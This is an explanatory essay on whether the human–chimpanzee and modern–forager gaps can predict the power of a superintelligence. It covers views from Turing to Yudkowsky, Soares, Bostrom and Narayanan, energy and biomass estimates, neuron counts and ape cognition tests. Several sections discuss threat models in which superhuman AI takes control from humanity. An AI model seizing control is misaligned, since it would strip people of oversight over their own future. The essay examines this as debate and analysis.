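# Comparing superintelligence to the gap between humans and other apes

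## What are the comparisons, and what are they meant to show?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody can study one yet, so people who argue about how powerful it could be look for precedents, and two come up often.

The chimpanzee comparison is between humans and their closest living relatives. The two have similar bodies and brains, yet humans have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees depend on humans to leave them forest to live in. The argument is that the gap between AI and humans could be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The forager comparison is between people today and people who lived before farming. Those foragers had much the same brains as people today but no metal, writing or engines, and modern societies do things every day that no forager band could have done.

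Both comparisons begin with a large gap in power. Human brains differ from chimpanzee brains, but the brains of foragers and their descendants hardly differ at all, which is why the comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about AI.

### Intelligence, power and culture

Intelligence is the ability to learn, predict and solve problems across many kinds of task. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that superhuman AI would probably end in human extinction, define it more exactly in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* divides the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is acting to bring about a chosen outcome. Anyone can score predictions against reality, for instance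 by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so good predictors who start from the same information converge on the same answers. Good steerers can choose different goals, as when two equally skilled generals fight on opposite sides. Anything that does this work counts as intelligent in its own domain, including the stock market when it prices shares and the chess program Stockfish when it forces checkmate.

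Power is the ability to change the world to suit one's aims, and it can grow without any gain in intelligence, as when a labourer swaps a spade for a bulldozer. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares erase this distinction. If intelligence includes steering the world, then every sufficiently intelligent system is a world-shaping agent by definition, yet an economist can understand markets without directing them. The charge of tautology is somewhat overstated, because Yudkowsky and Soares also give a substantive reason for linking prediction to steering. A physicist who wants better predictions has to plan experiments, and to change course when the magnets turn out too weak. But the objection does matter for the chimpanzee comparison, because someone who counts human dominance as part of human intelligence can't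 also use it as evidence that intelligence leads to dominance.

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Many animals use sticks and stones, and some shape them, but only humans build on the inventions of their ancestors, as the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) points out in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. A person's power therefore depends heavily on what other people have already worked out.

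The comparison depends partly on what superintelligence means. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Close the Gates* (2024) defines it as systems more capable than human experts or even whole institutions. Such a system would do theoretical physics better than the entire community of theoretical physicists. A machine that only outperformed each physicist individually would not qualify. Human power over chimpanzees also comes from civilisation, and a single unschooled human in a forest would make a much less impressive comparison.

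### Four claims

Writers draw four different conclusions from the comparisons, often in one breath.

Headroom is the claim that minds far above ours are possible. The usual support is a picture that Yudkowsky drew in his lectures and explained in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). Most people, he wrote, imagine a scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. His own scale puts the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left, and the line continues far to the right. He placed the idiot and Einstein near each other because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement. He added that evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over the meat, not for physics, and that people struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper despite having trillions of synapses. The cognitive scientist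 Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and thought Einstein belonged far off to the right. The picture makes it hard to believe that evolution stopped at the best possible mind. But it doesn't measure how far the line extends, and Yudkowsky admitted that the examples he placed at the far end came from science fiction.

Leverage is the claim that a small difference between minds can produce a large difference in power. The chimpanzee comparison is used mainly to support this claim. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that human and chimpanzee brains have the same large structures and that humans have no extra "engineering" module to explain the Moon landings. The main large-scale difference is that human brains are three or four times as big. If that modest change made such a difference to what a species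 can do, a modest improvement on the human brain might do so again. The forager comparison supports a related claim, that power can grow enormously without any change in the brain.

Jump is the claim that the change can be sudden. It rests on the same anatomical facts and on the pace of evolution. Brains grew in small steps, and the gap in achievement then opened quickly by evolutionary standards. The blog Slate Star Codex makes a related argument from Yudkowsky's scale. If the distance from an average person to Einstein is trivial compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee, then forecasters should distrust timelines in which AI passes slowly through the human range. The forager comparison is less suited to this claim because farming and industry, though fast compared with the evolution of the brain, still took some ten thousand years.

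The claim about control is that the less intelligent side loses its say over its own future. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online essay that later questions the comparison, gives the argument as follows: humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and humans now control the future of life on Earth, including chimpanzee life. Ancient foragers are not a parallel case, because the powerful people who came after them were their descendants, not a rival species.

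None of the four claims entails the others. Stockfish beats every human at chess, which proves that chess ability can exceed the human level, but it controls nothing outside the game. Loss of control doesn't require a jump. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at prediction and steering until they surpass us, whether quickly or slowly. Showing that AI progress will be gradual would therefore answer the claim about a jump but not the claim about control.

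### How the comparisons came into use

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, gave an early version of the comparison in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". He said that the possibility of being "superseded by the pig or the rat" threatens us with a similar humiliation, but that people don't worry about it because pigs and rats have lived beside us for so long without growing much more intelligent. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

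Later writers use the chimpanzee to stand for humanity's future position, whereas Turing's pig and rat are candidates to replace humanity. They differ from the machine in how fast it might improve. Turing said nothing in the talk about how large the gap would be. He was blunter about control in another remark of the period, which Aguirre quotes, saying that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them to take over.

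In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and wrote that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

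Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, also gave a reason for expecting a change as large as the rise of human life. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such experiments much faster still would begin a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. This version of the chimpanzee comparison at least includes a cause, the speed of trial and error. But Vinge doubted that speed was the full explanation. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight.

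Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007) begins on the savanna a few million years ago, when the ancestors of lions dominated with their teeth and claws. Then came soft-bodied creatures with no armour, no venom and fingers too weak to break a tree. An observer would have laughed at the idea that they could melt metal or alter DNA, but they went on to do both, and Yudkowsky credits all of this to the brain. He treats the gap between ape and forager and the gap between forager and astronaut as one, so he never considers how much of the progress came after the brain had stopped changing.

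In a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) used the comparison to make a point about control. He called *Homo sapiens* a first mover because it crossed a key threshold of intelligence before its chimpanzee relatives, and argued that the first AI past a comparable threshold might determine the outcome for everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the point to a wide public in *Superintelligence* (2014). The Oxford Martin School's summary of the book says that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws but humans have cleverer brains, and that the fate of our species would come to depend on a superintelligence as the fate of the gorillas now depends on us. We do have an advantage that gorillas lacked, since they did not design humans and, as the summary notes, we get to make the first move.

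The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the worry its best-known name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep control over machines more intelligent than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares opened their 2025 book with a chapter on intelligence as "Humanity's Special Power". According to a summary in AI Frontiers (2025), the book argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

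### The same foragers, the opposite conclusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find a reason for calm in the same history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute humanity's more recent gains in power to knowledge, tools and technology rather than biology, because ancestral and modern humans differ so little in body and brain. People who can alter the planet's climate are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. On this view, AI is another such tool, and it makes the people who use it more powerful, as earlier machines did.

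Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the picture of species lined up on a single scale, because nobody has a well-defined measure of intelligence that works across species. The psychologist Alison Gopnik similarly complains, in HeraldNet's *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, that AI researchers are prone to a folk idea of intelligence as a magical substance that people are born with in varying amounts. These objections count against reading distances off Yudkowsky's diagram, but much less against the control claim, which needs only a difference in what each side can do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they place their hope in keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous power.

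The two camps disagree less about the past than they seem to, because their comparisons isolate different factors. Foragers and modern people have the same brain but different bodies of knowledge passed down to them, so comparing them shows what that knowledge can do. Chimpanzees and humans have had equally long since their lineages split, but only the lineage with the larger brain built up much knowledge to pass down. A human brain may well be necessary for industrial power but far from sufficient. It is still an open question whether an AI would be more like a new tool for humans to use or a new kind of brain that can build and direct its own tools.

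### How an analogy carries evidence

People who argue by analogy take a known case where a feature went together with an outcome, and predict the same outcome in a new case that shares the feature. The prediction is only as strong as the cause the two cases share. A drug that works in mice will probably work in people if it acts on a receptor that both species have, but if it acts on something found only in mice, other similarities between the species won't help. Likewise, comparing AI to a bigger brain or a steam engine settles nothing until someone shows that the similarity includes whatever produced the gap.

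Evidence about the source of human power can greatly change a forecast about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives even odds to two explanations of that power, better individual brains and accumulated culture. She thinks a comparable step in AI has an 80% chance if brains were the cause and a 20% chance if culture was. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%. Evidence about apes and foragers that settled the cause would move her estimate to 80% or 20%, even if she learned nothing new about computers.

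Vinding argues that most of what separates humans from chimpanzees today, especially science and technology, arose through culture between early humans and modern ones. Because the step from no cumulative technology to some can happen only once, he calls the chimpanzee comparison a deceptive analogy and thinks it leads people to overestimate the chance that a single AI will suddenly pull ahead. In a written exchange with Yudkowsky (Ngo and Yudkowsky), the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests that culture might not be as sharp a threshold for AIs as it was for our ancestors. Our ancestors had no other intelligent species to learn from, whereas humans will be available to do whatever AIs cannot yet do, which should make AI progress more gradual.

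Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this. They say they do not know whether humans crossed the threshold because of communication, abstract thought, a mixture of many factors or something nobody has considered. They add that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest instead that some other missing piece, such as long-term memory, could play the same part. That is possible, but if the threshold for AI has a different cause from the human one, the comparison with chimpanzees is evidence only that such thresholds can exist.

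The four claims depend to different degrees on where human power came from. Headroom hardly depends on it, since how our minds came about doesn't affect whether better ones are possible. Leverage and jump depend on it almost entirely. Control falls in between. A people can lose its future to anything with enough power, but whether AI will come to have that much power, and hold it independently of its makers, depends largely on the source of ours.

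## How much more powerful are people today than chimpanzees or early foragers?

Power has no unit, so the size of a gap in power depends on what we measure. We can compare chimpanzees, foragers and people today on four measures: population, share of the world's mammals by weight, land occupied and energy used. None of these is the same as the ability to change the world to suit one's aims. Rats, for example, are numerous and widespread but control very little. The four measures have different faults, however, and they give different dates for when the gap opened.

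### Numbers, weight and territory

Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) reports a US Census Bureau projection of 8.2 billion people for July 2026. Chimpanzees are harder to count, and surveyors mostly work from the nests the animals build each night. The Red List assessment *Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016) gives a total of 172,700 to 299,700 for 2003, and its newer figures for the four subspecies add up to about 345,000 to 470,000. Chimpanzee numbers are falling, but the newer figures include a large population in the Congo that lay outside the species' known range. *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures* (Wessling, Whiten and colleagues, 2025) puts the current total below 460,000, against one to two million historically. If the true number is 400,000, there are about 20,000 people for every wild chimpanzee.

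Before farming, humans and chimpanzees were much closer in number. About 4 million people were alive 11,000 years ago, according to *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis. If there were one to two million chimpanzees then, there were two to four people for each chimpanzee. For comparison, about 45 million white-tailed deer are alive today.

Humans also far outweigh wild mammals. In *The global biomass of wild mammals*, Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023) collected population estimates for several hundred species and used them to model the rest. They estimated that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total and wild marine mammals about 40 million, compared with about 390 million for humans and 630 million for livestock. Humans thus make up about 36% of the world's mammals by weight. The estimate for wild land mammals is uncertain because the researchers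 had reported numbers for only 6% of species, but even the top of their range, 38 million tonnes, is about a tenth of the human figure. Wild chimpanzees, at roughly 50 kilograms each, weigh about 20,000 tonnes in total, or 0.002% of the weight of all mammals.

Four million foragers would have weighed about 0.2 million tonnes. *Circling the drain* estimates that all land vertebrates of the time weighed some 300 million tonnes, so humans made up less than a tenth of one percent of the total. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* points out that estimates of animal life that far back are shaky, and criticizes people for treating them as much firmer than they are. If the herds were larger than usually estimated, the foragers' share was even smaller.

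Much of the change is recent. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domestic mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Humans and their domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half.

Territory is the exception, because nearly all of the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans on this measure already existed when everyone was a forager. Chimpanzees have the widest range of any great ape. Humle and colleagues measure it at just over 2.6 million square kilometres, a little under 2% of the Earth's land, in a discontinuous belt from Senegal to western Tanzania. Foragers had reached every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed. Later peoples added Madagascar, Iceland, New Zealand and the remote Pacific islands,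 which are a small fraction of the land people now occupy.

### Adding up the energy

Energy is the most useful of the four measures because a body, a campfire and a power station all use it, and we can add up their use. The unit here is the watt, one joule per second.

*The energy allocation trade-offs underlying life history traits in hypometabolic strepsirhines* (Simmen, Morino and colleagues, 2021) lists a chimpanzee's daily energy use as 8,082 kilojoules, or about 94 watts. The figure pools chimpanzees with bonobos. The animals were not wild, but earlier comparisons found no notable difference in energy use between captive and wild animals of the same species.

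The best stand-in for early foragers is a living population. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues, 2012) measured the energy use of 30 adults among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, who hunt with bows, dig for tubers and got over 95% of their calories from wild food during the study. The participants drank water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The body loses the hydrogen only in water but the oxygen in both water and carbon dioxide, so researchers can use the difference between the two rates of loss to calculate how much carbon dioxide a person breathes out, and from that how much energy they use. Over 11 days the women averaged 1,877 kilocalories a day (91 watts) and the men 2,649 (128 watts), and the average of the two figures is about 110 watts.

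Foragers also burned wood, though the amount is a guess. A kilogram of dry wood releases about 16 megajoules, so each kilogram burned per person per day adds about 185 watts. If each person's share of the fire was 0.6 kilograms a day, that adds another 110 watts and brings the forager's total to 220 watts.

Humanity today uses roughly 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, of fuel and electricity. Food would add about one terawatt, too little to matter here.

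| | Number | Watts each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild chimpanzees today | 400,000 | 94 | 38 million watts |
| Foragers 11,000 years ago | 4 million | 220 | 880 million watts |
| Humanity today | 8.2 billion | 2,400 | 20 trillion watts |

All the wild chimpanzees in Africa together use less power than three large offshore wind turbines produce at full output. All the foragers in the world together used a little less power than one big nuclear reactor supplies. In total, foragers used about 23 times as much power as chimpanzees do, and people today use about 23,000 times as much as foragers did.

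Since these factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is to count doublings. It takes about 4.5 doublings to get from chimpanzees to foragers and about 14.5 more to reach the present. By that count, about three quarters of the gap opened after farming began.

Most of the growth since farming began, however, comes from the increase in population. There are about 2,000 times as many people as there were 11,000 years ago, and each uses about 11 times as much energy. Between chimpanzees and early foragers, population accounts for a factor of 10 and energy use per head for a factor of 2.3. Energy use per head is the more relevant measure of what an average individual can command. It is 94 watts for chimpanzees, 220 for early foragers and 2,400 for people today. People today therefore use 26 times as much energy per head as chimpanzees, compared with 530,000 times as much in total, and about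 a quarter of the doublings in energy use per head came before farming.

Many people use much less than the average. The demographer Frank Swiaczny says in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* that the poorer half of the world accounts for less than 10% of resource consumption. If energy use followed the same pattern, the poorer half would use under 500 watts each, not counting food, which is only four or five times what the forager got from the fire.

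All of the increase in human energy use since farming began has come through things people have built or domesticated, not through the human body. Pontzer and colleagues expected the Hadza to burn more energy than Americans and Europeans, but found no difference once they allowed for body size.

### How far the inputs matter

Two of the inputs, the firewood and the number of chimpanzees, are weak. Today's chimpanzee population is partly a result of modern human power. Humle and colleagues list poaching as the greatest threat to most chimpanzees, followed by the loss of forest to farms, mines and logging. Comparing today's depleted population with the foragers of 11,000 years ago credits those foragers with damage that people did later with guns and logging roads. The historical figure of one to two million chimpanzees makes a fairer comparison, though it is rough and doesn't date from the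 end of the ice age either.

| Change to the inputs | Chimpanzees to foragers | Foragers to today |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 times | 23,000 times |
| 172,700 chimpanzees (the low estimate for 2003) | 54 times | 23,000 times |
| 2 million chimpanzees (the high historical figure) | 5 times | 23,000 times |
| Foragers burn no wood | 12 times | 45,000 times |
| Foragers burn 2 kilograms each a day | 51 times | 10,000 times |

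Under the most extreme combinations of inputs, the energy gap between chimpanzees and foragers ranges from a factor of about 2 to about 120. The gap between foragers and people today is always at least a factor of 10,000. Measured in doublings, between about 7% and a third of the total gap opened before farming. Most of the energy gap is therefore recent, but the estimates vary too much to give an exact figure for the earlier part.

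### Were foragers any more powerful than chimpanzees?

The writer David Chapman thinks there was no gap in power between humans and chimpanzees for most of human history. In a passage from his book *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, he complains that writers on AI risk assume superintelligence would bring superpowers and rarely examine which powers it would bring, or how. He says they usually explain it by comparing humans with chimpanzees.

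Chapman replies that humans had their intelligence for hundreds of thousands of years without being more powerful than chimpanzees. He adds that technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that the gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from an increase in innate intelligence. He concludes that the role of intelligence in producing science and technology is mostly unknown. If he is right, people who use the chimpanzee comparison are crediting the brain with power that came recently from culture.

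The claim about industry is hard to dispute, because human brains can't have changed much since the 1850s, when wild mammals still weighed as much in total as people and their livestock. The numbers also give some support to the claim about foragers. There were only a few million of them, each using perhaps a little over twice as much energy as a chimpanzee, which hardly amounts to dominance.

But early foragers were more powerful than chimpanzees in some ways, and fire is the clearest example. Human ancestors were using fire hundreds of thousands of years ago, and no chimpanzee population makes it. Fire kept them warm, protected them at night and helped them get more from their food, and foragers could use it to burn off stretches of vegetation. Another commenter in the same discussion argues that anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking, grinding and other learned ways of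 preparing food, and that people badly underrate how sophisticated forager technology was.

The second reason is territory. Chimpanzees live where their bodies are suited to the environment, between 13 degrees north and 7 degrees south. Foragers crossed open sea to Australia roughly 50,000 years ago, which required boats, and later lived through Siberian winters, which required warm clothing. These technologies made a large difference, and they are much older than a few thousand years.

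Foragers may also have helped to destroy many of the largest land animals. Greenspoon and colleagues write that human activities have been the main driver of wild mammal extinctions since the late Pleistocene, the last part of the ice ages. They state this as background to their census and did not test it. The rival explanation is climate. The two causes are hard to separate in the Americas, because mammoths and ground sloths disappeared while the ice was melting and people were spreading. Australia provides better evidence for a human role, because its giant marsupials disappeared after people arrived but tens of thousands of years before that warming. Many of the lost species had also survived earlier swings between cold and warm. The evidence for climate is stronger in northern Eurasia, where woolly mammoths and woolly rhinoceroses lost much of their grassland as the weather changed. People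 were probably the larger cause overall, with climate adding to the losses in some regions, but there is no agreed figure for the share of each.

Even if humans caused most of the extinctions, they are weaker evidence of power than they appear. Large animals breed slowly, so a population can die out even if deaths exceed births by only a few each year. Humle and colleagues note that hunting often wipes out chimpanzees locally today because they, too, reproduce slowly and live at low densities. Also, power is the ability to get what one wants, and hunters who lived on large animals presumably did not want to run out of them.

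The dates partly support Chapman's claim that foragers were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but the settlement of other continents and the extinctions happened mainly in the last 60,000 years or so. Before that, the main evidence against him is people's use of fire. Foragers were more powerful than chimpanzees at least by the end of the ice age, but Chapman is right that for a very long time the human brain produced nothing like the power we now associate with it.

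### When an effect appears and when its cause did

Most of the measured gap opened without any comparable change in the brain. This is a serious problem for the claim that a brain three or four times as large explains the whole difference in power between chimpanzees and the people who landed on the Moon. The part of the gap that foragers had already opened is much smaller, whether measured by energy use or population, and it is the only part for which brains and power changed over the same broad period.

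The count of doublings divides the gap between two periods, not two causes, so it would be a mistake to credit brains with a quarter of the gap and culture with the other three quarters. Whatever made the later growth possible may have been in place long before that growth began. For example, nobody could read 10,000 years ago, because there was nothing to read. A survey at that date would have found zero literacy in both humans and chimpanzees, even though humans could have learned to read. Whether people had such capacities is a separate question from why they took so long to use them and why technology then accumulated.

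The size of the gap is also a poor guide to the size of its cause. The human population grew from 4 million to 8.2 billion in 11,000 years, an average increase of only about 0.07% a year. At that rate, a band of 30 gains one person every half-century. If a small advantage lets one population keep growing while another stays level, the first will become thousands of times larger given enough time, so the totals partly reflect how long the growth has lasted. This supports the claim that small differences between minds can have enormous consequences, though in the one case we have, those consequences took thousands of years to arrive.

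## How different are the brains and minds of humans and chimpanzees?

The chimpanzee comparison supports the leverage claim only if the difference between human and chimpanzee minds is small. The difference looks small judging by brain anatomy and some tests that compare chimpanzees with two-year-old children, but it looks much larger when the children are older.

### A larger primate brain

The human brain weighs about 1.35 kilograms, a little over three times as much as the chimpanzee brain, which weighs about 0.4. Researchers count neurons, the cells that carry signals, to find out what the extra weight consists of. In 2009, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues broke down four human brains into a suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons and counted samples. Their average was 86 billion neurons per brain. The review *Can a few non‐coding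 mutations make a human brain?* gives estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

Herculano-Houzel's group concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Among rodents, species with more neurons also have larger neurons, so brain weight rises faster than the number of neurons. Primate neurons stay roughly the same size across species, so a primate with three times the neurons has a brain about three times as heavy. The human brain fits that pattern. A later paper from the group, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, adds that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons elsewhere in the brain is also as expected for a primate, and is not the highest among primates. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that humans have no extra "engineering" module.

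The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from only four brains. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) calculates that a sample this small can only place the male average between 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same counting method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Across this whole range of estimates, humans have between two and three and a half times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

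The number of neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is probably a better guide to reasoning and language than the number in the whole brain, although part of its appeal is that it ranks humans first. The human cortex contains about 16 billion neurons according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, though individual counts in three studies ran from 7 to 32 billion. Estimates for the chimpanzee cortex are around 6 to 8 billion. Elephants show why the whole-brain count can mislead. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and under 6 billion were in the cortex.

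Human and chimpanzee brains differ not only in size and cell counts but also in how their cells connect and when they mature. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) describes brain scans in which the connecting fibres of the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, grew faster in human infants than in chimpanzee infants. It also cites evidence that this region expanded more than other parts of the cortex that combine information. But the primatologist de Waal, in *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, points to anatomical reports that the human frontal lobes are not exceptional. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure, since the prefrontal cortex is only part of the frontal lobes.

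The extra neurons come from a longer period of growth in the womb. In humans, the stem cells that produce neurons go through more rounds of division. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that in organoids, small lumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells, part of the division cycle lasts longer in human cells than in chimpanzee cells. Small changes in gene regulation (when and how strongly cells use a gene) might be enough to extend growth in this way. Humans also have some genes of their own, mostly altered copies of older ones. One, NOTCH2NL, keeps the stem cells dividing for longer. Another, SRGAP2C, makes connections between neurons more numerous and slower to mature. A modest set of genetic changes could therefore have produced a brain that is larger and somewhat differently wired.

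### What "98.8% the same DNA" measures

To argue that the difference is small, people often say that humans and chimpanzees share 98.8% of their DNA. Geneticists get this figure by lining up the stretches of DNA that have a clear counterpart in both species and counting the single letters that differ, which are about 1.2 in every hundred. The exact figure depends on which stretches they include. *Evolutionary dynamics of pseudoautosomal region 1 in humans and great apes* cites an estimate of 1.37 per hundred for the chromosomes other than X and Y. In a genome of about three billion letters, even 1.2% comes to more than 35 million differences.

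The percentage leaves out every stretch without a clear counterpart, such as DNA that one species has lost or has copied several times. Those stretches were hard to study until *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) provided nearly gapless genomes for chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a gibbon. In comparisons between ape genomes, 12.5% to 27.3% of a genome either failed to align or didn't match one-to-one. These stretches affected five to fifteen times as much DNA as the single-letter differences did.

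The 98.8% figure is still about right for the DNA it covers. Replacing it with about 80% would be wrong, because the range covers comparisons among several apes, not just humans and chimpanzees, and some of the mismatch arises because software can't reliably align highly repetitive DNA. Yoo and colleagues also found counterparts for at least 99% of human genes in the other apes, and slightly more than 1,000 genes that had been gained, duplicated or lost.

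Neither percentage measures how different the two species' minds are. Thousands of changes in repetitive DNA may have no effect, while a single change in a regulatory stretch can alter how long the brain grows. Looking for the changes that matter is more informative. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, for example, compares complete genomes from several people and several apes to find DNA that changed unusually fast in the human lineage, excluding letters that vary from person to person.

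### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

The largest direct comparison of human and ape minds tested two explanations of human ability. One is that humans simply have more general intelligence, in which case they should do better than apes at everything, and by similar amounts. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, proposed instead that young children have special skills for learning from and communicating with other people, and that these skills give them access to the rest of their culture's knowledge. If so, children too young for school should do better than apes on social tasks but not on physical ones.

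Researchers tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, and 10 on average, and lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, usually facing a human experimenter through a window or mesh. In the physical tasks they had to keep track of a hidden reward as cups changed places, choose the larger of two amounts, or work out from a rattle which cup held something. In the social tasks they had to copy a demonstrated solution, use or respond to gestures, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

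| Average share correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Cause and effect | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

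The pattern matches the prediction well, but it depends heavily on two tasks. Learning from a demonstration had only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The tie on cause and effect depends on a one-trial task in which participants had to use a stick to pull in a reward. 74% of chimpanzees succeeded, compared with 23% of children. On the other three tasks about causes, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Guessing may also have hidden some differences on the physical tasks, because participants could sometimes guess correctly on nearly all of them but on only a third of the social tasks.

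Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge part of this, suggesting that humans might specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are better at everything from the start, because chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and at tracking a reward as it changed places.

The most serious objection, raised by Read and colleagues, is that the study compared toddlers with mostly mature chimpanzees. They describe a later study in which Wobber and colleagues (2014) tested 48 children and 49 apes, all between two and four years old. The children did better on social tasks throughout. On physical tasks the two groups were level at age two, but then the children improved each year while the apes did not. Apes did improve between four and six, though more slowly than the younger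 children had. The children and chimpanzees in the 2007 study therefore tied because the children were tested at about the age when they catch up with much older chimpanzees.

Another objection is that human testers give human children an advantage. The blog Thinking as a Hobby (2008) complains that the experimenters talked to the children, and guesses that the children would have done much worse in silence. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies using the same social tasks found no sign that it mattered whether the partner was a human or another ape. They add that the apes were bolder than the children in the test room, and that boldness was unrelated to social scores. This shows that the apes weren't too frightened to perform, but not that they read human signals as easily as a child does. Dogs have done better than chimpanzees on social tasks of this kind and worse on physical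 ones, presumably because people have bred dogs to live with them. So the social score probably partly measures how well an animal gets on with humans.

Upbringing could raise or lower the scores. Sanctuary chimpanzees grow up in close contact with people, which should help them with human testers, but they also grow up without a normal ape family, which could hold them back. The 2013 chapter *The Evolution of Intelligence* warns that apes' abilities, like humans', vary greatly with rearing. It argues that anyone looking for the boundary between the species should test the best that adult apes can do. An average over a hundred sanctuary animals does not measure that best performance.

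### The chimpanzee who remembered numbers

A young male chimpanzee called Ayumu has become famous for beating people at a test of working memory, the small amount of information that a mind can hold and use while it does something. In 2007, Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* that Ayumu had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touchscreen. In the test, five numerals appeared in scattered positions, white squares then covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. Even when the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short a time to move the eyes around the screen, he was right on about 79% of trials. Nine university students were less accurate, and they got worse as the display time fell, while he did not.

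From this, Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults do. But Ayumu was the best of the three young chimpanzees in the project. His mother, Ai, was the best of the three older ones, and she scored below the students' average. The students also had no practice, whereas Ayumu had done many sessions. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, after which they matched Ayumu. Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two students 200 trials a day, five days a week, with the numerals visible for 650 milliseconds. After 15,000 trials each, the students were right 98% and 100% of the time at that duration, and they later outperformed Ayumu substantially.

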